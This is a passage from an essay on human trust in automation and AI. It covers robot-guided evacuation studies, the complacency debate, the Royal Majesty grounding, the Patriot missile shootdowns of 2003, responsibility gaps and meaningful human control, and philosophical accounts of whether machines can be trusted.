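The emergency seems to have mattered. Computerworld's *People trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* (2016) reported that participants in other experiments, which had no emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. People who can't see a safe route through smoke are less confident in their own judgement, which makes any guide more attractive. Participants may also have assumed the robot was built for fires because it appeared in one, and judged it by that purpose instead of its performance. Or they may have doubted that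 the fire was real, in which case following the robot would not have felt risky.

*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later, larger study. Researchers set off a smoke alarm during an experiment without warning the participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent of the 112 participants, who were tested alone or in groups, followed it. This is good evidence that people will follow a robot in an apparent emergency. It adds less to the finding about robots that have just made mistakes, because the study compared two approaches to designing the robot rather than good and bad navigation.

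Following a robot is not always overtrust. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, cites Alan Wagner and colleagues' definition that a person overtrusts a robot when she underestimates the chance that it will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. Someone who follows a robot because she has no better information may have estimated both correctly. The people who stayed away from a known exit because a robot pointed to a dark room are a clearer case of overtrust.

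Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor. The second option is more realistic, but it works only if people notice the warning. On the *Royal Majesty*, nobody noticed that the GPS unit was indicating a fault, although it did so for the whole voyage.

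### Performance trust and moral trust

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman (2021) distinguished two kinds of trust that a single rating can combine. Performance trust is the expectation that a robot will be reliable and capable, while moral trust is the expectation that it will be ethical and sincere. In their questionnaire, people rate each of these qualities separately and can answer that a quality does not fit the robot at all.

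People who followed the evacuation robot could have had either kind of trust, or neither. One person might have believed that the robot knew the way, while another might have thought it navigated poorly but would not deliberately lead her into danger. Designers can address the first belief by showing how often the robot makes wrong turns, but this would not change the second.

Moral trust is similar to what Lee and See call purpose, except that they trace the good intentions back to the designers, while Malle and Ullman ask what people expect of the robot itself. People's answers to the questionnaire can help to predict what they will do, whether or not moral trust in a machine makes sense. Whether people attribute intentions to the robot or to its designers also affects whom they blame. A passenger who thinks a robot has been insincere may direct her anger at the robot and overlook the company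 that wrote its messages.

### Is complacency an explanation?

Investigators often say that operators who missed a fault had become complacent, meaning they trusted the automation and stopped paying proper attention. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove this. An operator with many instruments has to divide her attention, and it makes sense to check the most reliable ones least often. Suppose the best schedule is to check a very reliable gauge once an hour. If a fault begins at a random time and lasts twenty minutes, she will miss it two times in three even if she follows that schedule. To show that she was complacent, an investigator would need to work out how often she should have checked the gauge and show that she checked it less often.

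In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the broader objection that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday label that researchers mistake for an explanation. An investigator may say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. No observation could disprove this explanation, and it doesn't help anyone prevent the next accident.

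One experiment from the 1990s that Lee and See describe seems to support the critics. It used a questionnaire meant to measure people's tendency towards complacency. People with high scores detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7 per cent. If complacency is a character trait that makes people miss faults, the high scorers should have detected fewer.

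Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied in 2010 by tying complacency to attention. They argued that it appears when an automated task competes with manual tasks and people shift their attention to the manual ones. Researchers can look for this by recording where people look or which information they open, and comparing it with what they needed to check. This can provide evidence of complacency whether or not anyone missed a fault.

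This account is testable, and the experimental results fit it. In one study that Lee and See cite, people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, whereas people in another study who also had other tasks missed many. Researchers got the same result as in the second study when they repeated it with experienced pilots and with rare faults. In a further study, ten minutes of manual control improved people's detection of later failures. These findings suggest that complacency depends on how managers and designers arrange the work, and that they can reduce it.

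Parasuraman and Manzey therefore answer the charge of circularity for experiments, where researchers can measure attention and set a standard in advance. Their reply helps less with accidents, because investigators seldom have a record of where people looked and already know which instrument turned out to be important.

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than thirty hours to find the fault, so Moray and Inagaki's argument doesn't excuse them. But "complacency" doesn't explain their failure well either, since they looked at the GPS every hour to copy its coordinates. The NTSB gave a more specific explanation. The officers had come to depend on the loud alarm, which was the backup, and stopped attending to the letters on the screen, which were the primary sign of a fault. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had called this "primary/backup inversion" in 1980. The explanation suggests connecting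 a loud alarm directly to the GPS unit, so that it sounds when the unit changes mode. The unit had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

### When trust falls but reliance does not

Researchers often try to reduce overreliance by lowering people's trust, but people may report less trust and behave as before. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests. Participants rated the erratic robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but were just as willing to follow its instructions. They carried out most of its requests, even when this damaged property or revealed private information. Patton and Wickens's review also found a weak link between trust and dependence.

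The ratings may still be accurate. According to John Lee and Moray, people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Suppose an operator's self-confidence is 50 out of 100 and a warning cuts her trust in the controller from 90 to 70. Her trust has fallen considerably, but she still has good reason to leave the controller on. A further drop to 45 might make her switch it off. Social pressure could also keep reliance steady, especially in a laboratory, where a participant may assume that the researchers want her to do as the robot asks.

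Whether a warning seems to work can therefore depend on how trust is measured. The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues included studies that measured trust by questionnaire, physical responses or behaviour. In the operator's case, the warning would have a large effect on her questionnaire answers but none on her recorded behaviour. A designer who wants her to take over before an accident needs to test whether she does.

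## 2004 onwards: who is responsible when nobody had enough control

Lee and See wanted people's trust to match what a system can do. Even when it does, a very reliable system sometimes fails, and it may hurt someone although everyone involved behaved sensibly. In 2004, the year Lee and See published their model, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would cause more and more harms for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

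### Matthias's argument

Matthias assumes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. His notion of control includes both knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives, which most philosophers treat as separate conditions for responsibility.

Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user by telling her what the machine will do. Everyone knows what candles do, so a user who burns down her house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Now suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible for that, and society bears the loss.

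Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it drives into a hole, no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle went wrong because of what it recorded on Mars.

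How much control programmers lose depends on the technique. They can read every line of a conventional program, and inspect and correct the rules in an expert system, which draws conclusions from written facts and rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. With reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, the machine may keep changing after the tests, and it has to make some errors to learn. Matthias's example is a 90-floor building with 16 lifts that adapt to the traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait.

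A human supervisor often can't restore the lost control, because the machine has better information than she does or acts too fast. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images and is meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. Bainbridge had made a similar point about computers in control rooms.

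Matthias's last premise is that we can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle the tasks. He concludes that we must either change our moral practices and laws or go on blaming people for things they could not control.

The argument is weakest on what the maker could foresee. The lift manufacturer could predict that some people would wait a long time, even if it could not predict that particular wait. Matthias replies that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts working within 1 per cent of their best performance, does not rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. But people are often responsible for harms they could foresee only in general terms. We blame a man who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though he could not predict which child would step into the road. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the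 manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. There is therefore a responsibility gap only when taking the risk was reasonable.

### Where trust comes in

Whether a risk was reasonable often depends on whether someone's trust was reasonable. Suppose Grace, a nurse at a rural clinic, uses the lung cancer program. Good trials have found that it almost never misses a cancer but wrongly reports cancer in 2 of every 100 healthy patients. Grace knows this, and she tells every patient with a positive result that it may be wrong and sends them to the city for a second test. Before the second result arrives, one healthy patient sells his shop to pay for treatment.

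Grace was not negligent, because her trust in the program was warranted and she acted on it properly. If she had overtrusted it and told him he certainly had cancer, she would be partly to blame for the sale. The programmer has a good defence too. Matthias argues that a programmer who has shifted the errors towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers, has done the best he could. So even when trust is warranted, a harm can occur with nobody at fault. As people's trust gets better calibrated, carelessness should cause fewer accidents, and such cases should make up a larger share of the harms that remain.

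Accidents that were nobody's fault happened long before machines could learn. This case is different because nobody at Grace's clinic can explain what in the image led to the program's result, whereas a pathologist who misread the slide would have had to explain himself to the patient.

An operator can also have good reasons to trust a bad system, for instance because her employer trained her to. Her trust is then excusable but not warranted. She may not be able to tell the difference, but it matters for everyone else, because whoever vouched for the bad system may well be at fault.

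### Sparrow's killer robots

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about war. He asked whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something we would normally call a war crime, such as deliberately killing soldiers who had surrendered. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its programmers determine what it does. Punishing the machine is pointless if it can't suffer. We could still blame the officers who order its use, but Sparrow objects that they would sometimes be "responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

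Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Sparrow's conclusion needs the further premise that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each wrongful death, which is a demanding standard. If a gust of wind carries a shell into a village, there may be nobody to blame, yet few people would ban artillery for that reason. Sparrow could reply that the shell did not select the village. Even so, an officer who knows that a weapon selects the wrong target once in every hundred attacks can weigh that risk, as an artillery officer does.

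### The Patriot batteries

Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, is much simpler than the weapons Sparrow had in mind. In 2003 it identified targets by criteria people had programmed in advance. But its crews had to trust it to determine what to shoot down, and official inquiries have described their training and how much time they had.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the Army for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Hawley says the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to defend against nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would have been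 few friendly aircraft to hit.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

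The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but this runs from when Patriot classified the aircraft to its destruction. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

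The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, likewise found that the Army had trained operators to trust Patriot's software. The Board thought the largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Because there were so many friendly flights, a rare error could still account for many of the shots. Patriot batteries shot down 2 of the 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but by Hawley's count these were two of only eleven engagements, so almost one in five was against an ally. "The system is almost always right" was therefore accurate across all flights but poor guidance for what to do when the missile symbol appeared. In Lee and See's terms, the training gave crews trust with low specificity. Crews could reasonably trust Patriot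 against ballistic missiles, since all nine of those engagements were successes or probable successes, but they had much less reason to trust it to tell a descending aircraft from an anti-radiation missile.

### The second aircraft

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they kept the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Patriot fired at once. Its missile searched for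 a target with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The new procedure had put a person back in charge of firing, but the command that authorised a launch looked like a command to prepare for one. The person in charge could have stopped the launch, but he did not know that the command authorised it.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account of the official summary. It reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, that each one's report made the others more confident, and that the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts agree that the order came from the command centre but disagree about what the person giving it intended. If interference produced both batteries' tracks, the second report was not independent confirmation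 of the first. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had made the same mistake when they checked the GPS against a chart plotted from the GPS.

### Was anyone at fault?

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

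The F/A-18 case is less clear. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what they were trained to do and the board was judging with hindsight. (Investigators of later road crashes also had to ask whether blame was falling on the nearest operator.) A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigation had also found violations of standard launch procedures, which the public summary did not explain, so we should not conclude that everyone at the batteries acted correctly.

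The Tornado crew's trust seems excusable, but it was not warranted. Hawley calls the Army's trust in the automatic mode "unwarranted" and traces it to overconfidence after the 1991 Gulf War, when there had already been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he warned officials against relying on that mode, but the Army reduced crews' training and experience. Hawley has an interest in showing he was right, but the Defense Science Board supports part of his case. It found that the identification system's poor performance was no surprise, because the system had performed poorly in many training exercises.

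The Army's ignorance is therefore like that of the man who threw away the booklet for the gym's wall button. Neither shooting fits Matthias's argument well, because Patriot's criteria were fixed and people had foreseen this kind of error. The responsibility gap was a practical one. Responsibility was spread over two decades of decisions by developers, trainers and commanders, and the inquiries mostly listed factors without naming people.

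### Meaningful human control

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That is sensible when most aircraft are friendly, but in a mass missile attack, operators who intervened too much could be overwhelmed. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a fast system. He complains that officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the controls was enough to meet a requirement for "positive human control".

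Philosophers have tried to define what would count as enough control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the political debate on autonomous weapons and proposed two conditions that such control must meet.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The soldiers defending Kuwait had reason to stop missiles and equally strong reason not to kill allies. Patriot responded to the first reason but largely failed to respond to the second. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

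The tracing condition in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* is that people can trace what the system does back to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". That person must understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. If Hawley is right about what the tactical director knew, the director did not meet this condition when he gave his order. Hawley understood the dangers of the automatic mode, but he had no authority over its use. A commander with both the understanding and the authority would have met the condition, even from an office far from the battery.

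Meaningful human control is thus different from directly operating a system. A well-designed system may satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it, but neither is met when a person approves every shot without understanding the system. Deciding whose reasons the system should track is harder when people want different things, such as when a battery's crew is eager to protect itself and a pilot needs to get home.

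In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says the concept is meant to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. Such control doesn't avoid all of them. Grace and the programmer both understand the cancer program and their own duties, and the program errs in the direction it should, but the patient still loses his shop and nobody is to blame. Meeting the conditions for meaningful human control makes it more likely that somebody can answer for a harm, which doesn't mean that person is guilty of it.

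### Four kinds of gap

In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that people had been using "responsibility gap" for four separate problems. Matthias had mainly discussed the culpability gap. The Patriot shootings show something of each:

| Gap | What is missing | In the Patriot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Investigators found no negligence by the Tornado battery's crew |
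| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the system's behaviour to the people it affects | The public summary did not explain how operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify the system's use to citizens | The Defense Science Board published a summary, but its full report is classified |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | Crews had little training in spotting false alarms |

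Separating these gaps helps because they have different remedies. Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, fears that people will treat an AI system's mistakes as malfunctions for which nobody is responsible. Her example is a bank that refuses a loan because of its model's output, which leaves the applicant with nobody to blame. A bank could close the moral accountability gap by requiring an employee to find out and explain the reasons for each refusal. This would help the applicant even if nobody deserved blame. Better training addresses the active responsibility gap and is the only one of these remedies that works before anyone gets hurt.

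### Those who deny the gap

Some philosophers think autonomous weapons never created a responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that these weapons are not wrong in principle. One form of the objection starts with whether the weapon really makes decisions. If it does, it is hard to see why it can't be responsible for them. If it doesn't, the decisions must belong to the people who built and deployed it. Sparrow's argument works only if a machine can decide enough to excuse its commander but not enough to be to blame itself. Such a machine is not obviously impossible, since a young child makes decisions that her parents can't fully control and is not to blame for them.

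Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can already allocate responsibility through the chain of command. This works well for role responsibility, because somebody always approved the weapon, wrote the rules and gave the order. The Patriot inquiries show its limits, because they identified failings at several levels without determining how much responsibility belonged to each. Engineers later tried to solve this problem with numerical measures.

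Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war, but suggest that a person of high standing could accept that responsibility in advance. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A general who signed for a weapon's mistakes would have a motive to test it properly, but it is doubtful that signing makes her morally to blame for an error she could neither foresee nor prevent. She has taken on a duty to answer for the error, and perhaps to resign or pay compensation, and that may be all that victims can fairly demand.

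In 2021, Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for reasons, criticising and demanding repair, and that some of these remain available when others don't. On his view, we might even correct or restrict the machine itself. This is persuasive for explanation and repair, since people can owe an explanation for harm that was not their fault, but less so for blame, because retraining the software will not satisfy someone who wants a culprit.

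In 2022, Peter Königs asked defenders of the responsibility gap to say exactly when it arises and why we should mind it. The first question addresses the weakest part of Matthias's argument, since a maker who foresees a certain rate of failures may still be responsible for them. For the second, suppose that pathologists in a region misdiagnose 40 patients a year and someone can be blamed for each mistake, while a program would misdiagnose 10 with nobody to blame. It would be hard to justify the 30 additional misdiagnoses to the patients affected. The example assumes that the program's error rate stays at 10. Blame is one of the things that make people correct their mistakes, so a health service that can't blame anyone needs another way to find errors and compensate the patients harmed by them.

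### Users as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, accepts that some AI systems are opaque and unpredictable. He proposes that professionals in medicine and war treat them as they would working dogs. A handler can't see into his dog's mind, and the dog may disobey, but he is responsible for its mistakes because judging when to take off its muzzle is a central part of his job. Wood argues that the person in charge of an AI system should likewise see herself as its handler, not its user.

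In his view, the handler's trust should come from familiarity more than from technical explanations. A pet's owner often trusts the pet more than an animal psychologist would, and a tank commander may sense that something is wrong with his tank before he can say what. Handlers should therefore take part in training the AI system, learn what data it was trained on, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they should have the authority to halt a strike. Afterwards, they should help technicians find out what went wrong.

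This improves on the blank cheque because it gives the responsible person some means of control. Patriot operators who had spent weeks trying to fool the system might have discovered that it could mistake a descending aircraft for a missile. But they would still have had only a minute to decide and no picture of the wider airspace. Calling them handlers would not have given them more time or information, and would have made it easier to blame them.

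Familiarity is also an uncertain guide to rare errors. Suppose a system makes a fatal mistake once in 20,000 uses. A handler who has worked with it 1,000 times has about a 95 per cent chance of never having seen one, so she will feel that it is safe. Wood's suggestion that handlers try to break the system addresses this well, but only for failures they think to test. His proposal is a sketch, and he reports no test of whether handlers' intuitions about AI systems are accurate.

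Wood acknowledges that the analogy fails in several ways. An error in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. A handler can learn to recognise the fear or excitement that makes a dog go wrong, but AI systems fail because of programming errors, enemy jamming or corrupted training data. A machine's failure may also be a sign of a much wider fault, while a dog's lapse is usually limited to one situation.

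Handlers may also become too attached. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who had tears in his eyes when he brought a broken robot to the repair shop and asked whether it could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armies use such robots partly so that soldiers don't have to take those risks. Wood suggests keeping the AI program separate from the machine it runs on, so that a handler can lose the machine without losing the AI partner she trained with.

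Wood also wants handlers to regard AI systems as teammates, though he acknowledges that the systems are not agents, at least not yet. This makes trust based on sincerity difficult. He thinks a dog and its handler can be sincere with each other, but finds it unclear how an AI system could be. Engineers could program it to give signals of sincerity, but a handler who knew that might trust it less.

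## 2010 onwards: can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Many philosophers go further than Wood, who doubted whether an AI system could be sincere. They think a machine can be reliable or unreliable, but that trusting one is a mistake, like feeling grateful to the weather. Others reply that people plainly do trust machines, and that a definition of trust should allow for this. Much of the dispute is about what the word "trust" means, but those who object to trusting machines also fear that people who call a machine trustworthy will not hold its makers responsible when it fails.

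Suppose Helen asks her doctor, Dr Shah, about a mole. He photographs it and runs the picture through a diagnostic program. The program rates the mole harmless, so he tells her not to worry. Eight months later another doctor finds that it is melanoma. Helen has never heard of the company that made the program. Did she trust the program, the company, or only Dr Shah? Who owes her an explanation?

### Betrayed, let down or disappointed

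In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) distinguished trust from reliance. When someone we trust fails us, we can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but does not betray him.

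Baier argued that to trust someone is to depend on her goodwill, which gives her a chance to harm you that you don't expect her to take. We can rely on people for other reasons, such as their habits or fears. If someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may stop trusting the strangers in the aisles but still rely on the security guards to frighten poisoners off. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, and trust him not to want them hurt. Helen probably both relies on Dr Shah's fear of being sued and trusts him to care whether she is ill.

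Later philosophers mostly agreed that trust is reliance plus something else, but disagreed about what. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call it the "extra factor". Karen Jones (1996) kept Baier's goodwill and added an expectation that the other person will be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that we are counting on her. For Richard Holton (1994), the extra factor is a readiness to feel betrayed if the person fails and grateful if she doesn't, which means treating her as responsible for what she does. The philosopher Katherine Hawley (not the engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot) explained it by commitment. Helen trusts Dr Shah to examine the mole if she believes he is committed to doing so and relies on him to keep that commitment. She neither trusts nor distrusts him to mend her car, because he never committed to it.

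These accounts can give different answers. Nancy Potter described a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. He has no goodwill, so on Jones's account staff who know his motive can rely on him but not trust him. On Katherine Hawley's account they can perhaps trust him, because he has a commitment to treat them fairly and they can rely on him to meet it, whatever his reasons.

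Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, complains that philosophers have forgotten the middle case in Baier's phrase, being let down without being betrayed. If a stranger tells you the wrong time, you have misplaced your trust, but he has not betrayed you. An author who never delivers a promised paper lets his editor down, but betrays her only if he sends it to a rival journal. Stout thinks that trusting someone means making yourself reliant on them within a joint undertaking, and that betrayal is possible only where the undertaking calls for loyalty.

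This correction matters for machines because people may be able to trust a diagnostic program even if it can't betray them. The stranger who gave the wrong time was trusted and didn't betray anyone either. Critics who deny that machines can be trusted need to show that a machine can't even let us down. That depends on whether it makes sense to feel let down by a machine. It isn't settled by the fact that people often say their car let them down, or that someone can feel betrayed by a phone.

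### The case against trusting AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, was responding to a European Commission expert group that had said people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. He sorted theories of trust into three accounts and asked whether AI could satisfy each:

| Account | What the trusting person expects | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
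| Rational | The other party will probably perform, for whatever reason | Satisfies it, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | The other party will act out of goodwill towards her | Fails, because it feels nothing |
| Normative | The other party will do what it ought to, and is open to blame if it doesn't | Fails, because it cannot be responsible |

All three accounts also require the trusting person to have confidence in the other party, to think it competent and to be vulnerable to what it does. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these conditions. Helen was vulnerable to the program's mistake.

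Ryan rejects the rational account because it ignores motives. Under that account, Potter's employees would count as trusting a boss who is merely afraid of the law. Ryan also borrows an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. She pointed out that people who agree about someone's record can still disagree about whether to trust him, and that former enemies sign peace treaties despite past betrayals. Neither would make much sense if trust were only a prediction from past performance.

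One of Ryan's examples comes from Herman Tavani, who imagined riding in a driverless car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses and resists his attempts to take control. Tavani feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to say Johnny betrayed him, because its programming left it no alternative. Ryan takes this as a clear case of disappointment. But Baier placed being let down between betrayal and disappointment, and associated it with trust. Tavani's excuse for Johnny supports Ryan better than his description of the feeling does, because we don't usually stay angry with someone who could not have acted otherwise.

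Ryan seems right that Dr Shah's program has no goodwill and that blaming it would be pointless. His treatment of the rational account is less persuasive, because it is largely a choice about how to use a word. Engineers who use Lee and See's definition have measured something real, and operators in the milk plant would still have watched a trusted pump less closely, whatever researchers called their attitude to it. Ryan can fairly say that we also need a word for the kind of dependence that makes betrayal possible, and that using "trust" for both this dependence and the operators' attitude makes them easy to confuse.

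Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, gives a reason for the distinction that depends less on definitions. Trust reduces the risk of depending on others, because people can respond to it. Telling a friend that you are counting on her to keep a secret gives her an extra reason to keep it. In a shorter piece, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al points out that trusting YouTube's algorithm will not make it recommend better videos.

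If Helen had told Dr Shah that her mother died of melanoma and that she was depending on him to get this right, he might have sent her to a specialist despite the program's result. The program would still have given the photograph the same rating.

Al uses this difference to explain why we can trust dogs and hospitals but not AI. Dogs and hospital staff can respond to the trust placed in them. Al even holds that a hospital could not be trustworthy if its staff were indifferent to their patients' trust, however perfect its care. Most patients would still choose that hospital over one with devoted staff and a high death rate. So even if Al is right about trustworthiness, it is only one of the things we need from those we depend on.

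The argument is limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Chatbots are a harder case because their answers depend on what the user types, so the words "I'm counting on you" might change an answer. For Al, the system would have to treat the user's dependence as a reason, rather than merely produce different output in response to the words. It is hard to tell from the output alone which is happening. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Jones wrote that machinery can only be relied on, but that agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted.

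### Trust as not asking

Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people do trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight, and that this is a problem for the orthodox view. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, proposes an account of such trust in which trusting something means no longer questioning whether it will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts his online calendar simply goes to the events it lists.

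This separates trust from reliance without mentioning goodwill. A climber whose only rope is frayed relies on it as much as she would on a sound one, but she worries about it throughout the descent. Ruth relied on her lane centring while doubting it, so she did not trust it in this sense either. Dr Shah trusted the program if he had stopped asking himself whether its ratings were right. Helen may not have known that he was using one, in which case she had no attitude towards it.

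Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, like Taddeo, connect trust with a lack of supervision. As Durán and Pozzi describe this account, a doctor has "simple trust" in a diagnostic system once she is ready to rely on it without further checks. Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things without monitoring them, so a lack of monitoring can't be what turns reliance into trust. Nguyen's account is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns what someone has stopped wondering about, and a busy doctor might skip the checks but still have doubts.

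Nguyen and Al can both be right, because Al describes how trust affects the trusted party and Nguyen describes how it affects the person who trusts. Not having to question everything is valuable, since a climber who kept thinking about her rope would climb badly. But the officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted wrong positions for more than a day because they did not question the GPS. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, a hospital that wants its doctors to trust a program wants them to stop asking whether it works, which is reasonable only if someone else keeps checking.

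### Trust that nobody chose

Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2012 that people grow up among other people and machines, and usually trust both before asking whether they should. Ryan's rational account instead assumes that a person looks at the evidence and then decides whether to trust. In Coeckelbergh's view, people can later examine a particular relationship, but not all of them at once, and they sometimes go on trusting despite good reasons to stop. He thought a robot could become part of such a relationship without having a mind. If it seems to speak, act freely and be a social partner, people may respond to it with what he called "quasi-trust".

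*Hinge trust* (2025) defends a related view, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. It describes a basic kind of trust that we must have before we can form justified beliefs. We place this trust in our own senses, in objects and in our surroundings, as well as in people.

This description fits most patients. Helen probably never weighed the evidence about Dr Shah's training, let alone the program's error rate. She went to the clinic because that is where people go when they are worried about a mole, and the program was part of the clinic. But explaining how trust arises doesn't show whether it is warranted. Ryan calls quasi-trust "misplaced trust", and Coeckelbergh himself thought designers should adjust how robots look, and what people expect of them, so that people can trust them appropriately. He also suggested people would trust robots more in societies where robots are already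 part of daily life, a prediction researchers could test.

Safdari argues in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* that mere reliance does not explain how people interact with robots and AI. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) accepts that people can develop something resembling interpersonal trust in a robot, because they perceive it as trustworthy and treat it that way. But the paper holds that current robots lack the properties that would make them either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

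Suppose Helen's clinic had used a talking robot that asked about her mother in a gentle voice. She might have felt that it cared about her, and told it things she would never have typed into a form. The robot would not have cared about her, nor could it have been cruel or deceitful.

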